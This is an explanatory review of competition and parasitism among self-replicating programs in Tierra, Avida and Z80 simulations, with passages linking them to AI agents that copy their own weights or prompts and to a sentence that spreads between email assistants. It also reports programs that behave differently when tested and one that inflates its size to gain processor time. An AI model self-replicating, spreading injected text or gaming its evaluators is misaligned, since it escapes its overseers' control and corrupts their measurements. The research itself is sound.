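# Competition, parasites, predators and defences among self-replicating AI systems

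## What it takes for software or machines to evolve

Programs that copy themselves imperfectly can evolve, and some become parasites of other programs. In Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran in January 1990, a single flipped bit could make a program miscalculate its own length and produce an offspring without the instructions for copying. The offspring still multiplied by running its neighbours' copying instructions, as Ray described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

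Ray worked in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software and machines. Its researchers have since watched self-copying programs compete for computing resources, kill one another and evolve defences. Their results are also relevant to AI systems, because a language model with the right tools can now copy its own files or write a program that trains another model.

### How a program runs

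A program in a computer's memory is a list of instructions, each at its own numbered address. The processor uses an instruction pointer to track the address of the next instruction. After executing that instruction, it advances the pointer by one, unless the instruction was a jump, which sends the pointer to another address. Some instructions do arithmetic, and others copy the contents of one address to another. A program with the right loop of copy instructions can write all of itself into an empty stretch of memory. If the copy is given its own instruction pointer, it runs as a second program.

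Both now need memory, which is finite, and time on a processor that can execute only so many instructions a second. Ray treated processor time as the energy of his digital world and memory as its space.

Memory permissions determine what one program can do to another. Permission to read an address lets a program inspect its contents, permission to write lets it change them, and permission to execute lets it run the code there. Ordinary operating systems keep programs out of each other's memory almost entirely. Ray gave his digital organisms weaker protection, in which each had the sole right to write to its own block of memory but any organism could read or execute the code of any other.

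### Copying, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection has four requirements. Individuals must reproduce (replication), their offspring must inherit their traits, including unusual ones (heredity), some offspring must differ from their parents (variation), and those differences must affect how many offspring survive to reproduce (differential survival). A program that only made exact copies of itself could spread to every computer on earth without evolving.

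In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could have heredity. His self-reproducing automaton carries a description of itself. It follows the description to build its offspring, and it also copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. A copying error therefore changes the description the child carries, and with it what the child builds.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, applied the scheme to very small language models. The genome is a string of Python code, and running it trains a neural network on the string itself. The network then writes out the string, with occasional errors, and the new string trains the next network. To test whether errors are inherited, Hintze padded a genome with comments, which Python ignores. One network wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling.

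To study selection, Hintze started with a deliberately poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each generation had a hundred genomes, and each genome could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The founder used 15.6 trillion to train its network and another trillion to produce each offspring, so it could produce 24. The next generation was a hundred genomes drawn at random from all the offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, and every viable genome had inherited the same two mutations, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate.

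In an earlier run, by contrast, Hintze selected parents only for replication speed, and a mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population went extinct one generation later.

Ray had a related complaint that in most evolutionary programs of his day, a simulator copied data structures and kept the ones that scored best, so the designer had decided in advance what counted as success. Organisms that copy themselves are not scored by an outside rule, and Ray expected them to find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of. This difference will also matter for AI systems, since people may breed them or they may evolve in an open environment.

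### Why worms copy themselves and do not evolve

Computer viruses first appeared in 1981 and later reached epidemic numbers on personal computers, according to Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*. Viruses replicate well, as do worms, which spread over networks unaided. But Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues wrote in *Core-Evolution* (1989) that they knew of none that had adapted to a new environment by mutation. This is partly because engineers go to great lengths to keep computer memory free of random errors, so the copies come out identical.

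Copying errors are rare, but they are nearly always fatal. In the machine code of a real processor, many instructions contain numbers, such as the exact address to jump to, and one altered bit can make the program jump into the middle of something unrelated. Ray estimated that the share of possible programs that work is virtually zero. Researchers call this brittleness, and it also occurs outside machine code. The first genome Hintze tested, which had no padding, produced 60 offspring over three generations. Of these, 17 contained errors, and all 17 were dead. One of them saved its network as "ox.tering.model", but the next step needed a file named "offspring.model".

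It is too strong to call software in general brittle, though. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, 14 of them production software, and ran each program's own tests on the altered versions. On average, 36.8% of these versions still passed, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 working variants of each, without using the test that would have exposed the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the bug.

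A program can pass its test suite without working correctly, so the true share of harmless edits may be somewhat lower. The size of the edit matters more than this. Schulte and colleagues moved around whole statements or instructions that already made sense somewhere in the same program, whereas a bit flip produces a new instruction at random. The brittleness applies to small random changes, so a worm that a person or a language model rewrote one statement at a time would be much more likely to keep working.

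### Coreworld and Tierra

Rasmussen and colleagues deliberately exposed programs to the kind of random errors that engineers try to remove. They started from Core War, a game in which programs share one memory and a program wins by making its opponent crash. Their simulator, which they named VENUS but which is now usually called Coreworld, had a ring of 3,584 memory addresses, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction. Each time a program copied an instruction, the copy had some chance of turning into a random one. Every address received computing power over time, and an instruction could run only if enough had built up nearby. The researchers called a world where computing power arrived slowly a desert and one where it arrived quickly a jungle.

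Programs that people had written for this world, including Core War contestants, died out within a number of generations, and other structures formed from their remains. In one jungle run, two large structures had formed after about 100,000 updates of the memory. They consisted mostly of two instructions, which together filled more than a third of the memory. One copies instructions, which spread both kinds, and the other splits an instruction pointer in two, which kept both kinds running. Damage at any one spot had little effect on the structures. Nothing comparable formed in the deserts.

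Rasmussen and colleagues called these structures cooperative, which seems fair, but there was little ecology to study in them. The organisms had no clear boundaries, and any two that met altered each other. Evolution also stalled after a few stages. In *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Adami attributed these problems to the world itself, where programs inevitably overwrote their neighbours as they copied themselves, and populations soon died.

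Tierra's write protection removed that problem, and Ray dealt with brittleness by inventing a more forgiving machine language. It has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so a flipped bit always yields another legal instruction. None of them contains a number, so a jump names a short pattern instead of an address, and the pointer goes to the nearest stretch of memory with the complementary pattern, much as one protein finds another by its shape. Colleagues had warned Ray that useful evolution might take years of work. He wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, to test the simulator. Levy's *Artificial life* (1992) quotes him as saying that he "never had to write another creature". Because the first attempt succeeded, Ray could not tell which features of the language had been essential.

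The language was also a safety measure. According to Levy, Ray first planned to release organisms made of real machine code into the memory of an isolated personal computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. About a year earlier, in November 1988, a Cornell student's worm had spread across the internet. That worm could not evolve, but if organisms that could evolve escaped, selection would favour the variants people found hardest to remove. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, who worked on artificial life at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggested using a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer with its own machine language. The organisms would be inert data outside that program.

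Ray's paper lists this danger first and adds two practical concerns. Organisms that depended on a particular real processor would become obsolete when it did, and real machine code might be too brittle to evolve at all. Ray noted that this brittleness could make the other concerns moot, since the danger depends on the code being able to evolve.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) makes it hard to maintain that real machine code cannot evolve. The experiment filled a simulated world with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s. Self-copying programs arose without an ancestor to start them off. The first kind used all 32 bytes for copying. A later kind relied on a single instruction that copies a whole block, needed only a few bytes, and more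 often still worked after random changes to one, four or eight bytes. It took over, so evolution had made the replicators less brittle. Replicating was much easier there than on a working computer, because the simulator places two programs side by side in 64 bytes of memory and a replicator only has to write into the space next to it. Hintze took the precaution of running every genome in a sandbox without network access.

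### Who gains and who loses

Once replicators share a world they affect each other, and ecologists sort the effects by who comes out ahead.

| Interaction | One party | The other party | Example in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | loses | loses | Two programs divide the time of one processor |
| Parasitism | gains | loses, but usually survives | A program reproduces by means of another's code or processor time |
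| Predation | gains | dies | A program destroys another and takes over its resources |
| Mutualism | gains | gains | Two programs each supply code that the other lacks |

The harm a parasite does to its host can be hard to identify. By Ray's account, Tierra's parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for the same time and space. In Avida, a later platform, the harm is clear because a parasite runs on processor time taken from its host. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) add in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that a parasitic relation in Avida may evolve into a mutualistic one under the right conditions. Labels such as "parasite" and "competitor" therefore describe a relation at a given time, and the same program may be a parasite to one neighbour and a competitor to another.

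Ray made a mutualism by hand, cutting his original organism into two shorter programs, each with part of the copying code. The two could reproduce only together, and they did so in a stable population. He did not know whether such a pair had ever evolved without his help.

### What could replicate among AI systems

The obvious counterpart to a genome in an AI system is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. An agent with access to its own weight file can copy it as easily as any other file. But the copy is exact, and as Hintze points out, evolution needs variation. Hintze ran 400 populations of tiny models whose copying program also altered a few weights at random. After up to 5,000 generations, their average score on a simple block-catching task had risen from 50% to no more than 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died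 out and twelve others stopped changing. In those twelve, mutation had disabled the line of code that alters the weights by turning it into a comment, and the lineages that no longer mutated had outcompeted the rest.

The result is evidence against random changes to weights as a way for models to evolve. It does not cover fine-tuning, in which someone copies a model and trains the copy further on chosen data, because Hintze did not test it. Developers routinely fine-tune models, and they then choose which variants to copy again.

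A model could also train a newly built one on samples of its own output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small published model. The new model trained on two billion tokens (word fragments), which took about two days on a rented high-end processor. On standard tests, it beat guessing by about a third as much as the original did.

An AI agent's code and prompts look more promising as a genome. An agent is a language model with tools and memory that let it act on its own, and agents may differ from one another only in a few text files, which are easy to copy. These files probably also tolerate changes better than machine code does, since a model can usually interpret a reworded prompt, and a model that edits code changes whole statements. Such an agent does not carry its own model and would have to find one to run on. It can still be a replicator, since viruses use a cell's machinery and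 no known organism makes everything it needs.

An even smaller replicator is a pattern of text that spreads from agent to agent, such as a sentence in an email that causes any assistant reading it to put the sentence into its own messages. The text relies entirely on its readers to copy it. Copies would vary because language models paraphrase, but this also puts heredity in doubt, since a few retellings might lose whatever made the sentence spread.

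## Competition for processor time and memory

Two programs compete when each harms the other only by using up something both need, which for self-copying programs is processor time or memory. Neither runs the other's code or damages it.

When an organism in Avida finishes copying itself, the simulator puts the offspring in a neighbouring cell of a grid and erases any organism already there. The review *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021) calls this competition for space, and notes that it favours organisms that copy themselves quickly, before a neighbour's offspring overwrites them. Overwriting resembles predation because the occupant dies, but the parent gains only space, just as it would from an empty cell.

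### Three growth laws

Whether competitors can live side by side depends largely on how a type's growth changes as the type becomes common. A simple model captures this:

dx/dt = k·x^p − φ·x

Here x is the number of copies of one type, k is its copying rate, and the exponent p sets how growth depends on numbers. The last term is dilution, the removal of copies by death or outflow at a rate φ per copy. This rate is the same for every type and adjusts to keep the total population constant. Dividing by x gives the growth per copy, k·x^(p−1) − φ, so whichever of two types has the larger k·x^(p−1) gains on the other. Suppose a slow program has k = 1.0 and a fast one has k = 1.1.

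A program that copies itself unaided has p = 1, because twice as many programs make twice as many copies. Growth per copy is then k − φ, however common the program is. The ratio of fast to slow programs grows as e^(0.1t), so it doubles about every seven units of time. A fast mutant that starts as one copy among a thousand slow ones is as common as they are after about 69 units, and after another 69 it outnumbers them a thousand to one. The slow program eventually dies out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which one competitor eliminates another by making better use of the same limiting resource. A smaller advantage only delays the outcome. If the fast program had k = 1.01 instead of 1.1, exclusion would take ten times as long.

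With p = 1/2, growth per copy is k/√x − φ, which falls as a type becomes more common. The two programs balance when 1.1/√x₁ = 1.0/√x₂, where x₁ is the number of copies of the fast program and x₂ the number of copies of the slow one. The fast program is then 1.1² = 1.21 times as common as the slow one, so it makes up 55% of the population and the slow one 45%. Any starting mixture of the two reaches this balance.

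When a program can be copied only by meeting another of its own kind, p = 2 and growth per copy is k·x − φ, which rises with the number of copies. The fast program then beats the slower one only if it starts with more than about 48% of the population. A new mutant starts as a single copy, so it almost always disappears, even if it copies itself twice as fast as the other programs.

The square-root law comes from chemistry. Short strands of genetic material can copy themselves in a test tube, but each strand tends to stick to its copy, and a stuck pair cannot replicate until it separates. The more common a strand becomes, the larger the share of its copies stuck in pairs. If strands stick only to their own kind, each type slows only its own growth.

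Taken literally, this law lets any number of types coexist, a result theorists have called the "survival of everybody". *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a flaw in the formula. As x approaches zero, k/√x becomes infinite, so nothing can go extinct. The paper instead models the sticking and separating directly. In this model, a rare strand seldom meets its own kind, so it grows exponentially at a finite rate. If that rate is lower than the common dilution rate, the strand dies out, so coexistence is possible but limited.

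They also added a strand that does not stick to its own kind, apart from the brief pairing after each copy. This strand grows exponentially and sets the dilution rate for the whole community at its own growth rate. Any type that grows more slowly than this when rare goes extinct. The other surviving types keep fixed concentrations, and any increase in total concentration goes to the exponential grower. Two exponential growers cannot coexist.

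Software has no obvious counterpart to sticky strands. A copied program runs independently of its parent, so it is natural to start by assuming p = 1, which implies competitive exclusion.

### Who survives in Tierra

Tierra's memory, called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. A run begins with one ancestor program that is 80 instructions long. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its two ends and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then obtains a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and divides. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and each later copy takes 813 because the program does not measure itself again. After about 400,000 executed instructions, about 375 organisms fill the soup.

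From then on, two parts of the simulator determine which organisms survive. One, the slicer, gives each organism a short burst of processor time in turn, and the experimenter chooses how the burst depends on the organism's length. If every burst is the same, short organisms do better because they have less to copy. If bursts grow in proportion to length, size makes no difference, and if they grow faster than that, long organisms do better.

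When the soup is more than about 80% full, the reaper frees memory by killing the organism at the top of a queue, which newborns join at the bottom. An organism moves up a place when one of its instructions fails, and it can move down by successfully executing either of two instructions that often fail. Organisms therefore mostly die in order of age, but defective ones die sooner. The reaper's killing corresponds to φ in the growth law.

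Ray ran pairs of self-copying programs against each other with mutation switched off and the slicer set to favour small sizes. Each trial began with one individual of size 79 and one of another size.

| Opponent of size 79 | Course of the trial | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | The two populations soon settled into a small cycle that repeated exactly | None |
| 82 | The cycle broke down after about 4 million instructions, and numbers then varied chaotically with no advantage to either size | None |
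| 89 | Size 89 declined without any cycle | Size 89, in under 1 million instructions |
| 93 | Steady for about 1 million instructions, then chaotic | Size 93, after about 6 million instructions |

Oddly, size 89 lost faster than the longer size 93. Ray called it a "metabolic cripple" because it executed about 40% more instructions than normal for each copy. So length mattered only as a rough guide to copying speed, which k measures.

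The trial against size 80 is harder to reconcile with p = 1, where any advantage should eventually be enough to win. This is probably because organisms produce whole numbers of offspring. According to Ray, organisms in a newly filled soup generally reproduce only once before the reaper gets to them. One that copies itself 1% faster still leaves one offspring, so it gains nothing unless its competitor is slow enough to miss a birth. The growth law treats populations as continuous quantities, so it can miss this effect in a soup of a few hundred organisms.

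Exclusion was clear when the differences were larger. Ray also started a soup with twenty size classes of self-copying programs and no parasites. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest classes remained.

When mutation was on, competition drove genomes to shrink. Ray tried eight mutation rates over runs of 500 million instructions. A rate of about one mutation per individual every four generations gave the fastest improvement without risking the death of the community, and higher rates often killed it. In runs that differed only in their random numbers, genomes stopped shrinking at different lengths, including 30, 27 and 22 instructions, and longer runs did not shrink them further. The smallest program copied itself in 146 processor cycles, against the ancestor's 839, a 5.75-fold gain. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The rest came mostly from a copying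 loop that executed six instructions, instead of ten, for each one copied.

Under other slicer settings, competition for processor time did not produce small, efficient programs. When the slicer favoured neither large nor small genomes, they stayed 80 to 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 within another million or two. In one run that favoured large organisms, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions.

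In a run of fifteen billion instructions, the slicer gave each organism a burst of processor time equal to the size of its block of memory. One organism present at the end had a genome of 36 instructions, but it doubled that number before obtaining memory, so it held a block of 72 and received twice the processor time. It had also evolved to copy three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop, which saves on checking and jumping. Both adaptations got more copying done, but only the unrolled loop made copying more efficient, while doubling its stated size exploited the slicer's rule for allotting time.

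### One population splits into several

All of Tierra's organisms share one supply of processor time. In Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, an organism receives extra processor cycles if it outputs the result of a particular logic operation on random binary numbers supplied by the environment. Fortuna and colleagues explain that the only logic instruction in Avida's language is NAND ("not both"), so organisms must build every other operation by combining NANDs.

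The bonus for an operation is ordinarily the same however many organisms perform it, so the whole population can converge on the most rewarding set of operations. But experimenters can also tie each operation to its own resource, which *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) describes as creating the potential for specialists to coexist stably. In a version that Cooper and Ofria presented in 2002, organisms use up the resources, so the reward for an operation falls as more organisms perform it.

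In 2004, Chow, Wilke and colleagues used that version to test whether one ancestor would split into several types (*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*). They provided nine resources, one for each of nine logic operations. Each resource flowed in at a constant rate and drained away in proportion to the amount present. The population was fixed at 3,000 organisms, with genomes of 100 instructions and an average of half a mutation per copy. Newborns replaced organisms chosen at random from the whole population, so there were no neighbourhoods to protect weak competitors. There were no parasites or predators. The ancestor could copy itself on a basic allowance of energy but could not perform any of the nine operations.

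The researchers varied the inflow from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update (Avida's unit of time), with 25 runs at each rate. They counted each group of close relatives on the family tree as one species.

At the lowest inflows, the rewards were too small to make performing an operation worthwhile, and the organisms that took over lived on the basic allowance, as their ancestor had. At intermediate inflows, organisms with new operations evolved, and the number of species rose towards a plateau, with at most six coexisting. At the highest inflows, the number fell back to one. The resources for the simplest operations were then plentiful enough to support the entire population, so the fastest-growing specialist in those operations won, and organisms with harder operations could not establish themselves.

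In one run at an inflow of 1,000, six species shared the resources. One specialised in a single resource, while another used five. Each species was the largest consumer of at least one resource. This is good evidence that the split was ecological, because the species had been grouped by family relationships alone.

The coexistence was also stable, at least with mutation off. When the researchers tested whether a species could recover from being rare, all six soon returned to their usual numbers. A rare species had an advantage because its preferred resources went unused and built up. As it became common, it drew them down and its growth slowed.

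A resource that its users deplete therefore has much the same effect as a growth exponent below 1. As in Tierra, every organism in Avida copies itself unaided, but a type's growth per copy falls as the type spreads. When the resource flows in too fast for the organisms to deplete it, this effect disappears and the types no longer coexist. Kovács and colleagues found that more resource also reduced coexistence among their chemical strands, but because it raised the dilution rate that every strand had to outgrow.

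### Competition among the first copiers

Ray and Chow's group each began with a program that could already copy itself. In a soup of random instructions, programs that can copy themselves first compete with those that cannot. Andrew Pargellis reported in 1996 that self-copying programs could arise from random beginnings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed this again in 2024, both in a minimal language called BFF and in Z80 machine code, without giving the programs a goal or score. Cicala and colleagues reused that design in 2026 and added tasks, so that programs could compete by being useful as well as by copying.

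The programs lived in 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 cells with one program per cell. Each niche had its own polynomial for its programs to calculate. In each round, every program had a one-in-64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The simulator then paired programs, 95% of the time with a neighbour on the grid and otherwise with a program from anywhere in the population.

Before an interaction, the simulator tested one member of the pair on three input numbers. If the program failed, the interaction went ahead with probability 0.3. If it passed, the probability was 1.0, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for the processor steps it had used. In an interaction, the simulator ran the joined pair from the first byte of the tested program for at most 512 instructions, then wrote the resulting bytes back into the two cells. The simulator did not copy programs itself, so a program that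 solved its polynomial but could not copy itself had more interactions but no offspring.

The first successful copiers, which the researchers called Load–Push, were chains of instruction pairs. In each pair, one instruction loaded two bytes into the processor and the other wrote them into the partner's half of the memory. Because the copiers had no loop, the chain filled the whole program and left no room for sums. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could do the sums but could not defend their cells by copying, so the number of niches with a solved task fell.

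The compact copiers that replaced them used the Z80's block-copying instruction, LDIR. The shortest version the researchers tested used two bytes to set the destination and two for the instruction, which left 28 bytes free. The number of solved tasks recovered and then exceeded its earlier level.

LDIR copiers were less brittle than the other kind, so a greater share of their offspring could copy in turn. Their free bytes could also hold code for the task, which gave them more interactions. Speed mattered little, since either kind could fill its partner's cell within one interaction.

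The researchers separated the two advantages by removing the tasks. LDIR copiers still took over, though more slowly, so robustness alone was enough. The researchers then disabled LDIR and closely related instructions, leaving only LDD, which copies one byte at a time. Copiers built around an LDD loop evolved and took over when there were tasks. Without tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds, ten times the length of an ordinary run.

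In all of these runs, replicators competed for the same cells, and one way of copying displaced another. Programs gained an advantage first by copying better, and by doing useful work only when it fitted in the remaining space. In a comparison where the simulator copied the programs, the population solved more of the harder polynomials, so carrying their own copying code reduced the programs' ability somewhat.

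The charge for processor steps had an effect that recalls Tierra's organism with the double-sized block. Most programs adapted to the charge by evolving an instruction to halt once they had the answer. A minority evolved to halt only when the simulator was testing them. During a test, one of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) held the input number, which was zero only one time in sixteen. During an interaction, the register always held zero. These programs checked the register, halted early if it was not zero, and otherwise went on to copy themselves. Because the charge applied only to tests, they saved processor time where it counted against them.

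### When competitors can coexist

Competitors coexist when each type, as it becomes common, limits its own growth more than it limits the others'. Tierra has no built-in mechanism for this. A common organism crowds the memory and lengthens the queue for processor time for every organism, so the faster copier displaces its competitors unless they are closely matched. Interaction among organisms is not enough for coexistence. According to the 2021 review, a stable community needs several ways of making a living, and organisms using different ones must be able to live alongside each other.

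Standard theory also holds that when types differ only in which resources they use, the number that can coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of separate limiting resources. Chow and colleagues supplied nine resources and never saw more than six species. At high inflows only one species was left, because all nine resources were still present but none was limiting any more.

Nearly everything in software can be converted into processor time, but resources are still separate if they run down independently. The six species in Avida all received their reward as processor cycles, yet they could live together because each drew its cycles from a source it could exhaust without depleting the others'.

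## Parasites: programs that reproduce with another's machinery

When two programs each copy themselves unaided, the faster one usually displaces the slower. The outcome changes if the faster program has no copying code of its own and must run its rival's, because it then cannot reproduce without the rival.

A parasite is a replicator that reproduces by using the code, energy or copying machinery of another replicator, its host, usually without killing it outright. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (Vostinar, Skocelas and colleagues, 2021) instead defines parasitism by who gains and who loses. It uses "commensalism" for a relation in which one party benefits and the other neither gains nor loses. A program can run another's code without directly harming it, so the two definitions can classify the same program differently, as they do with the parasites in Tierra.

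### Competitors, predators and cheaters

A quick way to tell a parasite from a competitor is to remove the other program. A competitor then does better because it has more memory and processor time to itself, while a parasite does worse. An obligate parasite, which has no other way to reproduce, dies out.

Predators and parasites both do worse without their victims, but a predator gains by destroying its prey, which ends the relationship. A parasite needs its host's machinery to keep working at least until the copying is done. Vostinar and colleagues leave predators out of their review partly because a predator does not usually live in close contact with one particular victim for long.

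Cheaters are harder to separate from parasites. A cheater benefits from a cooperative arrangement without contributing to it. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are short programs. Programs in Stringmol copy other programs that bind to them, not themselves, and some of the programs they copy have lost the ability to copy anything. Such a program cheats the whole population and is also a parasite of whichever program is copying it.

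According to *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023), researchers have called defective copies of this kind parasites since at least Manfred Eigen's work in the late 1970s. Spirov objects that in the simplest cases they are only freeloaders that use up limited resources. But they rely on another replicator's machinery to copy them, so "parasite" seems a fair name.

### One flipped bit

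The instructions of Tierra's ancestor program are numbered 0 to 79. Instructions 0 to 22 measure the program's length, and 23 to 39 form a loop that calls the copying routine and splits off the offspring. The copying routine occupies 40 to 74 and is followed by a marker for the end of the program.

The markers are patterns made from two do-nothing instructions, which Ray wrote as 0 and 1. The pattern 1100 marks the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. They differ only in the third position, which is instruction 42 in the copying routine's marker. The machine codes for 0 and 1 differ by a single bit, so flipping that bit in instruction 42 turns the copying routine's marker into a false end marker.

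A program with this mutation searches forward for its end and stops too early, at the false marker. To calculate its length, it takes the address just past that marker, 44, adds one for the spacer instruction that closes the genome, and subtracts its starting address, 0. It gets 45 instead of 80, so it obtains a block of memory for 45 instructions and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into it. Judging by Ray's printed listing, the parent must already have run a neighbour's copying routine to do this, because the mutation removed the marker of its own routine.

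Ray named the offspring 0045aaa, for its length and for being the first genotype of that length. It has the measuring code and the reproduction loop, but almost none of the copying routine. The false end marker is now at the program's actual end, so 0045aaa measures itself correctly and can have offspring of the same length.

The Tierra parasite 0045aaa cannot reproduce alone because its code lacks a copying routine. It obtains memory and calls a routine marked 1100. The simulator then searches outward in both directions for the nearest match, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions, and may find it in another organism's block. Tierra protects blocks only against writing, so the parasite's instruction pointer can move into the neighbour's code and run the copying loop there.

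The loop contains no addresses, so it copies from and to the addresses in the registers of the processor running it. Here that is the parasite's processor, whose registers hold the start of the parasite, the start of the new block and a count of 45, so the loop copies the parasite. When the count reaches zero, the routine's last instruction returns the pointer to where the parasite made the call. The parasite splits off its offspring and starts again. Meanwhile, the neighbour's own instruction pointer keeps running normally.

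Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions of a run. Ray's archive of genotypes contained 191 of length 45, but no more than 13 of any other length below 72. Either the same mutation happened many times or the mutant's descendants diversified unusually well, and the count alone does not show which.

### Why the parasite gains and why it cannot win alone

The ancestor executes about ten instructions for each one it copies, and 839 in all to produce its first offspring. The parasite has 35 fewer instructions to copy, which saves about 350 executions, so it needs roughly 490. If every organism receives the same burst of processor time, the parasite can make about 1.7 copies for every one the ancestor makes. Most of this advantage should disappear if bursts are proportional to length, but Ray studied parasites in soups that favoured small organisms.

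The parasite's speed helps it only when a host is within reach. A search limit of 200 instructions in each direction covers 400 instructions, or room for about five ancestors. Suppose each of those five places holds a host with probability h, independently of the others. The chance that a call finds no copying routine is then (1 − h)^5, so about 3% of calls fail when half the places hold hosts, and 59% fail when a tenth do.

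A failed call also counts as an error, which moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. A parasite without hosts therefore stops reproducing and tends to die sooner.

These effects produce a cycle. While hosts are common, the parasites reproduce faster and displace them. As hosts become scarce, more parasites are out of reach of a copying routine, so their calls fail and they die. The hosts, which can copy themselves anywhere, then fill the free memory, and the parasites spread again. When Ray put 0045aaa in a soup with the ancestor, the two coexisted indefinitely in a stable cycle of this kind. He compared it to the cycles in ecologists' predator–prey equations.

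When two self-copying programs compete, each one's copying rate k is a property of its code. A parasite's k instead rises and falls with the number of hosts, so the parasite loses its advantage as it displaces them.

To observe this ecology without evolution interfering, Ray switched off mutation and also required that organisms breed true. He needed the second rule because parasites copy sloppily and move pieces of code between organisms. He had not worked out how, but suspected that parasites cannot distinguish living code from half-finished offspring or from the code of dead organisms, which the reaper leaves in memory.

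### Sixteen size classes instead of eight

Ray also reran his trial with twenty size classes of self-copying programs, this time adding the parasite 0045aaa. After 30 million instructions, the parasite and fifteen of the twenty host sizes remained, compared with eight host sizes in the trial without the parasite.

Ray suggested that this was a "keystone" effect, in which one species keeps a whole community diverse. In the best-known example, the ecologist Robert Paine removed a predatory starfish from a stretch of shore and saw mussels crowd out other species. Ray kept mutation off in his ecological runs, so the parasite must have prevented or delayed extinctions. The comparison cannot show which, because it covers only one point in time.

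Ray did not investigate why parasites helped a variety of hosts persist, as Vostinar and colleagues note. Tierra only partly fits a common explanation for such effects, which is that parasites do best by specialising in the most common host, holding it back and giving rare hosts a chance. A parasite in Tierra runs the nearest copying routine, which most often belongs to a common type, but this does not harm the routine's owner. Parasites do harm by crowding the soup, which affects every organism in it. Perhaps the rise and fall of the parasites disturbed the community so much that the smallest hosts could not finish displacing the others, but Ray's experiment did not test this.

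In 2011, Luis Zaman and colleagues studied how parasites affect host diversity in Avida, as Vostinar and colleagues recount. The parasites lived inside a host and took some of its processor cycles. To enter a host, a parasite had to perform at least one of the same logic operations as the host. Hosts that evolved with parasites were more diverse over long periods than hosts that evolved alone. They were still more diverse when the researchers stopped all mutation after an initial period, so part of the effect was ecological. Parasites also increased the diversity that new mutations produced.

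In 2017, Fortuna and colleagues allowed only beneficial mutations in hosts that were evolving with parasites, and the variety of traits among the hosts fell significantly. Much of that variety had apparently come from mutations that gave no immediate advantage.

These results are stronger than Ray's because they separate the ecological effect from the effect of new mutations. They may not explain Tierra, though, because in Avida an infection slows down one particular host, so parasites can hold back a common type directly.

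### When the host loses nothing directly

Tierra's parasites harm their hosts only as competitors, and Ray called them "commensal parasites". That term is contradictory under the definitions in Vostinar and colleagues' review, because commensalism does not harm the host. They suggest comparing Tierra's parasites to brood parasites such as cuckoos, which take up space that the host's own offspring would need. The comparison fits the loss of space, but a bird that raises a cuckoo also spends effort feeding it, whereas Tierra's parasite does all the copying on its own processor time.

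*Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* uses mathematical models to show that host and parasite can reach a stable balance only if the parasite's reproduction does not depend on the environment's carrying capacity, the limit on how large a population it can support. The paper concludes that a successful parasite must get energy and building materials from its host, as well as replication. 0045aaa gets only replication. It still persisted alongside the ancestor, but in a cycle rather than a stable balance, and in a soup where organisms can use only nearby hosts.

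It still makes sense to call 0045aaa a parasite, because it dies out without hosts, whereas a competitor would benefit from their absence. The hosts lose only memory and processor time, but the parasites can compete with them for these only by exploiting them, since the parasites could not exist if other programs could not use the hosts' code.

Parasites in Avida reproduce only inside other programs and can draw no energy directly from the environment. They carry their own copying code but lack the energy to run it, the reverse of parasites in Tierra. In the experiments of *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, an infecting parasite took 80% of its host's energy, in the form of processor cycles, and left the rest for the host's own reproduction.

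A parasite's host must itself be a replicator. If using outside machinery were enough to make a program a parasite, every digital organism would be a parasite of the virtual machine it runs on. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that self-copying programs leave most of the work of construction to the virtual machine, which allocates memory, decodes instructions and schedules processor time. But the virtual machine is part of the programs' environment, and because it does not reproduce, they cannot reduce its number of offspring.

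### Turing parasites

A parasite can also live off a host without running any of the host's code. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) models hosts and parasites as simple machines that guess bits. Turing parasites are named after the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads symbols from a tape.

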